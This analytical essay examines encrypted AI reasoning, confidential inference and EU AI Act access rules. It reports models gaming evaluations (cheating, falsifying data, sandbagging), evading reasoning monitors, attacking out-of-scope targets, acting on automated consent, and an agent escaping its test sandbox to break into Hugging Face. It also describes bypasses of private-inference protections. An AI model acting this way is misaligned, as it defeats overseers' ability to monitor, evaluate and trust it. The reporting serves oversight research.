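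OpenAI has also kept the right to withdraw zero data retention. After warning a customer in writing, it can make particular models ineligible and keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, an arrangement it calls Private Retention. Its staff do not read these logs unless the law requires it. That exception suggests OpenAI has some way to decrypt them, since it could not comply alone if only the customer had the keys. To investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can also let staff read content that its classifiers flag. The two companies' policies are therefore closer than they looked in August, because Anthropic grants exceptions to its retention requirement and OpenAI can withdraw the zero retention it offers.

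Private Safety Processing also depends on evidence that customers can't read. OpenAI wants it to detect misbehaving agents, such as one that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. A customer who gets such an alert will want to know why the agent carried on. The customer's records contain what the agent did, but the agent's raw reasoning is in encrypted blocks. OpenAI's staff presumably can't read the reasoning either, because zero data retention bars them from reviewing customers' content, though software may be able to. OpenAI could let the customer read the reasoning by decrypting the relevant blocks whenever it sends an alert.

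### Protected hardware and attestation

Staff who don't have the keys can still get at the text of a conversation, because software has to decrypt it before analysing or answering it, and a computer's administrator can normally copy whatever is in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. The processor isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment.

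Early trusted execution environments (TEEs) had little memory and needed specially written software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer, which can run ordinary programs. According to the LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple already handles some requests from its devices this way, and Meta does so for AI features in WhatsApp.

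In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a paper on how to run language models in such machines. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Anthropic's introduction to the paper, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, gives the aims as protecting users' data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

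Those aims require checks by different parties. To protect its weights, Anthropic must verify that a machine is running approved software before letting it decrypt them. To protect its data from Anthropic, a hospital must verify the same thing, using evidence it can check without relying on Anthropic's word.

The evidence comes from attestation, which uses the same kind of hardware-signed certificate that could vouch for a token count. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how a service can use it:

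1. The provider publishes the source code for the software that will handle prompts, along with a fingerprint of the finished program.
2. The protected machine starts, and its hardware signs a certificate that contains the fingerprint of the code it is running.
3. The customer's software checks the certificate and compares the two fingerprints before it sends anything.
4. The customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the code inside the protected machine can read it.
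5. A small program in the machine decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model, and the answer travels back encrypted.
6. The provider keeps the certificates in a public log, so that an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

If the published code stores nothing and the certificates match it, the customer has technical evidence of zero data retention as well as a promise. An ordinary contract can't provide such evidence, because customers can't see whether a company has deleted their data.

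The added delay seems modest. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system of this kind for Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 chips, both already on sale. For each request, its checks and encryption added less than 10% to the model's compute time. That figure is for a small model, Llama-3 8B, and excludes any slowdown from the protected hardware itself.

OpenAI showed its own version, Private Inference, at DevDay on 29 September. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had begun testing it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). It is at the alpha stage and has no published price (凤凰网 [ifeng], 2026, *OpenAI测试“私密推理”*). OpenAI has not explained in detail how it works, nor said who is testing it or when others can use it (IT之家, *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*). An OpenAI employee involved in the project said the company was acquiring more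 confidential computing capacity.

Private Inference could strengthen Private Safety Processing. If the monitoring software also ran inside a protected machine and customers could inspect its code, they could check that only an alert's type and severity leave the machine. OpenAI has not announced such a combination.

### Where private inference has failed

Several smaller companies already sell private inference. Andrew Miller, who has reviewed some of their systems as a volunteer, found that attackers and researchers had bypassed the protection without breaking the hardware's encryption.

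Phala, which sells only private inference, lost most of its business in November. HD Moore, a security researcher, had planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers to see whether anyone would use them. As a result, OpenRouter, the reseller that sent Phala most of its traffic, disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. OpenRouter's traffic to Phala fell from at least 40 billion tokens a day to nothing after 11 November. Attackers had breached a Phala server through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected machines. The server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Customers whose software required a valid certificate should have been safe.

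Between 6 and 8 November, someone exploited two weaknesses to run malicious code in the part of NEAR AI's service that decrypts customers' prompts. The company serves its models with SGLang, an open-source program with an administrative function for updating a model's weights. That function can be made to run any code sent to it, so it should be protected by a password, but NEAR AI had not set one. The only barrier between the function and the internet was the program that passes customers' requests to the model, which also had a flaw. The certificates were accurate throughout, because the hardware had correctly identified the software, even though that software was vulnerable.

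The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had come close to finding the flaw. It had published a review of every version of the software since July. In August it reported that the function had no password, and in September that only the one program protected it. It did not notice that the function could run code or that the program was faulty. The reviews were public, so NEAR AI had at least two months to set a password.

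Venice resells access to protected machines and advertises end-to-end encryption, meaning that nobody between the customer and the machine can read the conversation. However, the machine encrypted its answers with a key sent in an unencrypted part of the request, and Venice's own server rewrote that part every time. A Venice employee, or anyone who broke into its servers, could therefore have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, missed this flaw before a researcher known as KTibow reported it. Miller does not report that anyone exploited it.

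These cases suggest that an outside auditor with the source code, the fingerprints and the certificates can establish which program ran on a given day, and can look for places where the operator could change what runs without the certificate showing it. The certificate doesn't show that the program is free of mistakes, and it doesn't cover dashboards, resellers or anything else outside the protected machine. The failures come from small companies whose software few people had checked. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software, from 2025, and of no bug bounty programme that covers these services. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford much better security.

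They are also more secretive. Volunteers could examine NEAR AI's missing password because its code and settings were public. If OpenAI keeps the code for Private Inference to itself, a certificate will let a customer confirm that today's program is the same as yesterday's, but not what the program does with a prompt. OpenAI could instead show the code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and have the auditor publish the fingerprint of the approved version. The auditor would have to repeat the work whenever the code changed. At NEAR AI, teemoon had dozens of versions to review in about four months. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's private systems, lists software updates among the unsolved problems.

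## GPT-6 Astra and what outside evaluators can read

Auditors of the Private Inference code can learn how OpenAI handles a prompt, but not how the model reasons about it. A few outside organisations can read raw reasoning, usually for a short time before a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes what several of these organisations could see. The report also acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is less informative to a reader than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

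### Who could read Astra's reasoning

OpenAI's own software reads the most, monitoring the raw reasoning and actions of every Astra session that uses tools, including training runs and tests. At launch, OpenAI extended a similar system to customers of Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API. The system looks for agents that go beyond their instructions, for example by deleting data without being asked, and it can pause or end the conversation. When it stops a conversation, customers don't always get a detailed explanation, because OpenAI has to keep its zero-data-retention promises.

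Some stateless customers get weaker protection. If their requests use neither persistent reasoning nor a continuous connection, the system still checks each request and can send an alert, but it can't link the requests or pause the conversation.

| Reader | What it could read | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring software | Raw reasoning, actions, inputs and outputs | Does not cover Astra in the older Chat Completions API |
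| OpenAI's internal attack testers | Raw reasoning and the company's safeguard policies | None stated |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Raw reasoning before launch, and summaries through the ordinary API | Too little time to test monitorability on longer tasks with tools |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Raw reasoning | Two days of a three-day test |
| Four private firms that tried to defeat the safeguards | Which stage of the safeguards blocked a request | The card mentions no access to reasoning |
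| Customers | Summaries at most | Summaries often missing in UK AISI's tests |

OpenAI published the findings of UK AISI and Apollo in its card but did not state what they had agreed to about confidentiality or publication. UK AISI also found that the API left out up to 80% of the reasoning summaries in long simulated cyberattacks, a problem that affects ordinary customers too. The institute had planned to use those summaries to monitor the model during its cyber tests.

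Evaluators can measure a model's performance without reading its reasoning, but they may need to send its hidden state back to it to do so properly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two ARC Prize scores for Astra on a test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, when the test software also returned its opaque reasoning state and used compaction in long conversations. Most of the difference therefore came from data that ARC Prize could store and send back but not read.

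### METR's terms

Of the outside evaluators, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has explained its terms most fully. The alignment and monitorability sections of Astra's card include no work by METR, but METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR raw reasoning through the API, a version of the model without its usual safety restrictions, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and information about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

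In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions. METR says it changed no conclusion because of the review and can freely publish anything that depends only on public information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

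METR evaluated GPT-5 under an agreement of this kind in August 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* describes METR's report as unusually open about its non-disclosure agreement and legal review. Since then, the terms seem to have changed less than the difficulty of evaluating the models. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon, its main measure, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that the model completed half of the tasks that take people that long. It concluded that GPT-5 did not pose a catastrophic risk through automated AI research, uncontrolled copying of itself or sabotage.

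METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. An evaluator that missed the cheating would have published something close to the higher figure.

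### What the raw reasoning added

UK AISI's test of Astra shows what an evaluator gains from the hidden text. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so its actions harmed nobody. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the task, including open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

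Astra asked the user for permission to take certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An evaluator who saw only the question, the reply and the attack might have concluded that Astra mistook the reply for consent, a misunderstanding that clearer messages might prevent. In some cases, however, Astra's raw reasoning identified the message as automated, so the model went ahead despite a sign that no person had agreed.

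The same text also gave UK AISI a reason to be cautious, because in it Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it has correctly judged to be fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But the institute notes that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. The institute was still running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

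Apollo similarly found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

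Apollo also couldn't use Sol as a baseline for this awareness because it had never had access to Sol's reasoning. It used the older GPT-5.5 instead, whose rate was 27.7% at the same high setting.

### How much Astra's reasoning reveals

OpenAI measures monitorability by giving a model a task and having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor sees the first model's reasoning, its actions or both, and OpenAI compares the monitor's verdicts with the known truth. The score, called g-mean², combines the share of cases the monitor catches when the behavior occurred with the share it clears when the behavior didn't occur. If the two shares are multiplied, as the name suggests, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

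At most reasoning lengths, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol, both when it saw only the reasoning and when it saw everything. It did better on Astra when it saw only actions and answers. Most of the drop came from Astra's reasoning being shorter, and more often empty or nearly empty, so it lacked evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths.

The gap remained in one set of health questions. OpenAI's change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra explained them in its reasoning as if it had reached them independently. It acknowledged the influence in its final answers more often than Sol did, so someone who read only the hidden reasoning would have missed acknowledgments that the customer could see.

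| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an instruction about how to reason, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such an instruction in UK AISI's own test | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on maths problems without any written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance that a monitor caught from the reasoning, after OpenAI told the model to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
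| Simulated Codex tasks in which the reasoning mentioned a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The first two rows weaken the earlier finding that leading models can barely control their reasoning. Astra reached 60.9% in a range of lengths where GPT-5.5 reached 1.7%. In the earlier study, telling a model about a monitor also made little difference, but with Astra it sometimes made a large one. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target while a monitor read its reasoning. The monitor caught 100% of the attacks when Astra was not told about it and far fewer when Astra was, although OpenAI had not told Astra to hide anything. The same kind of warning had no such effect in a different test.

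The underperformance test matters to outside evaluators because they rely on a model trying its best. OpenAI told both models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The table shows how rarely the monitor caught Astra doing this when OpenAI also told it to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra trying to underperform covertly. Because OpenAI asked for this behaviour, the results show what Astra can do when told to, but not how likely it is to do so unprompted.

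Monitors that saw both the actions and the reasoning did much better in most of the sabotage tests, and caught every attack on the planted target. OpenAI also gave Astra maths problems hidden inside ordinary programming work, which normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor with full access always noticed. Astra apparently can't yet reason at length without leaving a trace in the text.

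Decryption recovers only what the model wrote, so an auditor with the key to every encrypted block would learn a lot about Astra's long tasks and much less about its short ones. UK AISI also found Astra's style more compressed than Sol's. A reader can generally follow it, but phrases with no clear meaning have become more common, and some would make sense only to someone who knows OpenAI's internal terms. Even with the full text, an auditor may need OpenAI to explain it.

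### Better behaved or harder to read

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because a company that notices small offences has a better chance of noticing serious ones. It said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Astra, released about ten weeks later, fits the description. In a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, but some of the drop could come from weaker evidence, because the monitor judges misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating remarks. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer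 serious flags, though that check also depends on the reasoning.

Results that don't depend on the reasoning are more convincing. OpenAI planted a weakly protected target outside some very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether the models attacked it. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra probably behaves better than Sol in situations like these. It is harder to establish whether Astra also behaves better when it doesn't suspect a test, and the raw reasoning is becoming a worse way to find out.

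The cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released later in September, was worse than Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. It obeyed instructions about how to reason 23.2% of the time, compared with Astra's 60.9%. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released in November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the November card, it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has no plan to fix this, but in September the company had listed several lines of research, including looking for the cause and monitoring the model's internal activity directly.

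### Reasoning that never becomes text

A few days before the launch, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the model's performance but made less of its reasoning visible. The report raised the possibility that part of Astra's reasoning never becomes text. Fortune (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer.

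As Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains, a language model processes text through a stack of layers, perhaps 100 in a leading model, and then produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model writes an intermediate result as text, called the chain of thought, then reads it back and goes through the layers again. A looped model can instead send the intermediate result straight back to an earlier layer as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers are only beginning to learn to read such lists, so nobody could inspect that step the way a monitor reads a sentence.

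Anyone with the key can read the text in an encrypted block. Looping can remove the need to write that text, leaving nothing to decrypt.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm, and said OpenAI had limited the looping so that the reasoning stayed legible. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, also thinks the report overstated the danger. He argues that reusing layers adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. A model that computes more per token may need to write less, but so may a bigger model.

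Raschka's argument makes looping less strange, but a bigger model that writes less is also harder to monitor. UK AISI's measurement of 30.9 minutes matters more here than what produced it. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives roughly 15 to 40 minutes, based on a broader set of tasks. The same researchers had earlier expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. OpenAI does not plan to let customers turn off Astra's written reasoning.

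OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It is also fairly confident that it did not train on the reasoning to any significant extent, which it had long argued would make the reasoning unreliable for monitoring. It found that the greater control was correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning, but did not say whether the architecture had contributed to that ability. Outsiders have little information, so *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* infers the likely design from The Information's report, which compared Astra's architecture with a published research model.

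Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring a model's opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of steps it can compute without putting anything into words. A 100-layer model that went through all its layers four times before each token would have a depth of about 400 per token instead of 100. Redwood wants AI companies to share how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. A company could probably publish such a number without revealing the design, and evaluators would know how much to trust the model's text before reading it.

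### How much access evaluators should get

METR argues that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether models are really improving or just learning to evade the monitors. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to learn, for example, what the monitors had flagged and missed in earlier versions. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that its risk report earlier in the year could put a limit on risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed, partly because it had deeper access. It thinks regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising than a single assessment of each model at launch.

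OpenAI writes in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, that the results show the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The main candidate is examining the model's internal numbers while it runs. To do that, an outside evaluator would need more than an API that returns raw reasoning, and would probably have to work on the developer's own computers.

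Developers have good reasons to limit such access. METR itself considers it very reasonable for a company to check a report for trade secrets, and companies that trust evaluators to keep secrets can tell them more. For example, METR might not otherwise have received OpenAI's account of its internal incidents. The reasoning from real use also contains customers' information, and customers with zero data retention have been promised that people won't read it. Astra is good enough at hacking that a leaked copy, with or without its safety restrictions, could do serious damage.

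These reasons justify secure rooms, confidentiality agreements and checks for secrets, but not a veto over conclusions. OpenAI and METR already had an informal understanding that the review wouldn't change METR's findings, so writing it into the contract would be a small concession for OpenAI. The EU has its own rules on external evaluators, but METR worked under an agreement with OpenAI, the company it was evaluating. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a proposed standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, to which METR staff contributed.

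Confidentiality doesn't explain the short testing periods either. Apollo was already allowed to read Astra's reasoning, so more time would not have exposed a new kind of secret. It would have delayed the launch or required OpenAI to give evaluators access earlier.

In September, OpenAI promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that its models were aligned, but it did not quantify the limit. Evaluators could help enforce such a promise by running the same tests on the raw reasoning of each successive model, but Apollo could not do that for Sol and Astra.

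## What European law requires of logs and access

METR and Apollo Research could read raw reasoning because OpenAI agreed to show it to them. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, gives regulators access that companies can't refuse. It also requires organisations to keep logs of high-risk AI systems. For most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a log full of ciphertext probably doesn't break that rule, because the rule covers few of the systems they build and doesn't mention reasoning, though some critics think such a log does break it.

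### When the rules apply, and to what

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or judging whether a person is creditworthy. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, the same day that *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*, a post on Vaughan's Codex blog, warned that the deadline was nine days away.

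| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Commission enforcement against makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus also preserves an exemption for systems already in use. If a bank launches a credit system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Moving the system to a new model might count as such a change, though the regulation doesn't settle this. AI companies often retire old models, so the exemption may not last long.

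Suppose a bank uses Codex to maintain its software and a credit agent that its developers built on a GPT model through OpenAI's API. The credit agent reads loan applications, looks up the applicants' accounts and recommends a decision to a loan officer. It is high-risk because it judges people's creditworthiness. The bank is the agent's provider because it built the agent, and its deployer because it uses it. Codex is not high-risk, because ordinary programming is not on the list of high-risk uses.

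The AI Act classifies a system by what it does, not by its user's industry, so its logging rules don't cover a bank's coding agent. This limits the compliance gap that *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* suggests encrypted instructions may create in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, another EU law, may help the bank more with Codex. It has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and covers their technology suppliers. When a supplier's service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. A bank that relied on Codex to maintain its payment system could argue that these rights extend to the instructions its agents exchange. OpenAI could reply that the rights are for checking its performance and security, not for reading every message.

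### What the logs must record

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the text of the main logging rule. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events must help people to identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, to monitor it after its release, and to supervise its daily operation.

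The article doesn't define "event" or mention reasoning. Vaughan quotes it as requiring logs sufficient for "full reconstructability of algorithmic decisions", but those words come from a website about the Act and aren't in the article.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Although these systems are among the most sensitive the Act covers, the minimum contents do not include the intermediate steps that led to a result.

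The bank's credit agent can meet a similar standard without logging the model's reasoning. Its log can record the application, the account data the agent looked up, the model version, the recommendation and the loan officer's name, none of which OpenAI's encryption affects.

The argument for including more in logs relies on the purposes in Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because they don't capture the unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight that cause many serious failures.

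The credit agent could fail in this way if the bank had built it from several agents. Suppose the parent agent tells a subagent to check an applicant's income and ignore money from abroad. The subagent reports that the income is too low, and the bank refuses the loan. If OpenAI's service has encrypted the instruction, the log contains the account data and the wrong conclusion, but the bank can't read the instruction that caused the mistake. It might refuse hundreds of people with foreign income before anyone noticed the pattern.

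An instruction is also more clearly an "event" than reasoning is, because it has a sender, a recipient, a time and an effect. Encrypted reasoning therefore probably doesn't breach Article 12, but encrypted instructions inside a high-risk system might.

The bank would be responsible for that breach, because Article 12 governs the design of the high-risk system and the bank is its provider. The bank could avoid it by having its own software pass tasks between agents in readable form.

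Two other articles slightly strengthen the case for readable logs. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs, and the bank's staff can't interpret ciphertext. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system interpret its output correctly. A clear list of the facts behind a recommendation might be enough for a loan officer to do that, and raw reasoning could mislead the officer if it omits what influenced the model. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on these articles, and the guidelines could settle whether delegated tasks belong in the log.

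### Logs that one company holds and another can read

Deployers must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 19 gives providers a similar duty. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes retention as a shared obligation in which each party keeps the logs it controls. Banks must keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires, possibly for longer than six months.

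Neither article specifies who controls a log that one company stores and only another can decrypt. If control means possession, the bank controls the encrypted blocks in its files, which it can copy, delete and send back to OpenAI. On that reading, the bank would meet its duty by keeping the blocks for six months, even though none of its staff can read them.

If control means being able to read the log, the bank doesn't control the encrypted blocks, and OpenAI might. But under zero data retention, OpenAI has the key and no copy of the blocks, so both companies could argue that they don't have to keep the log. Taking control to mean possession is more natural, since the duty is to keep logs, and it at least preserves the blocks for someone who can get them decrypted.

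Even so, the blocks are useful only while the key exists. If OpenAI deleted a key after three months, for instance to protect people whose logs had leaked, the bank would still store its blocks for the required six months, but nobody could read them. The logging articles don't require a model supplier to keep a key for as long as its customers keep their logs.

The bank's best way to get access is through its contract. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Under the Omnibus, breaches of this duty can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The bank could ask OpenAI to promise readable copies of agents' instructions, or to decrypt particular blocks on request and give notice before it retires a key.

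However, OpenAI only has to provide what the bank needs to obey the Act. If Article 12 doesn't require reasoning in the log, Article 25(4) doesn't entitle the bank to it. OpenAI can also decline to sell its model for credit decisions.

If a financial supervisor can't finish investigating the bank because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can also ask for help under Article 75(3) from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. The AI Office can compel the model's maker to provide the information, and must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. The decrypted reasoning behind one loan decision might count as information about the model, but OpenAI could argue that it is information about the bank's use of the model.

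### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has far stronger powers over the companies that make general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 91 it can request their documentation and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, either because that information is insufficient or to investigate risks on a European scale. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts.

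An ordinary API would return summaries and ciphertext to the Commission, as it does to any customer. In July 2026, the Commission adopted more detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

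The regulation doesn't mention reasoning, but these terms easily cover it. OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's raw reasoning, so an evaluator with the same access as employees could too. The company must also make sure that technical constraints don't materially impede the evaluation, and encrypted reasoning would be such a constraint. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company can't learn the test questions.

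Experts working for the Commission would be in a stronger position than METR was, because the regulation gives a company no right to approve an expert's findings. A company can object to the choice of an expert, and it gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission fines it.

The Commission must also consider whether an expert had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it may disadvantage the people with the most practice reading raw reasoning, because they got that practice through agreements with providers.

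The Act addresses the companies' concern about copying with a duty of confidentiality. Article 78 requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. The July regulation extends these duties to experts and requires the Commission to check their security before appointing them. A leak is still possible, but regulators do not train competing models.

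These powers let the Commission check the model's maker by putting its own questions to a model and reading how it reasons, but they don't give the bank or its customers anything to read. The AI Office has additional powers over Codex under the Omnibus because OpenAI makes both the tool and the models behind it. The AI Office can order OpenAI to provide access and explanations and to retain data. But the Act imposes few duties on a coding tool, so the AI Office has little to enforce with these powers.

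### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and commits signatories to have independent outside evaluators test them before release, unless a model is similar to others already shown to be safe or the company searches and can't find a qualified evaluator.

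The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, but does not set this as a minimum. Apollo had only three days with Astra.

Signatories to the Code also agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. This covers the strongest version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with both versions' chains of thought where available. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data.

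So the three companies have accepted in principle that some outsiders should read raw reasoning. But the companies choose the evaluators and set the security conditions, and the Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are enough. A company can withdraw from the Code and try to show compliance another way.

### Requests since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents AI companies and dealt with the requests.

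Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Only a formal decision can compel an answer. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might know what a company's hidden reasoning contains.

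The next requests followed two sets of incidents during safety tests. On 9 July, an OpenAI agent in a hacking test found an unknown flaw in its isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the solution to its test. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems.

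The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October and sent further questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. She said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

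The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans formal investigations, which could open in December or January. According to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information. It has therefore not yet used its power to evaluate a model in these cases.

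The agents' raw reasoning would be useful evidence because it could show whether they recognised that Hugging Face was a real company and not part of the test, and whether anyone monitoring the reasoning should have noticed sooner. It comes from the companies' own tests, so no customer's privacy is at stake. Press accounts of the Commission's questions don't mention the reasoning.

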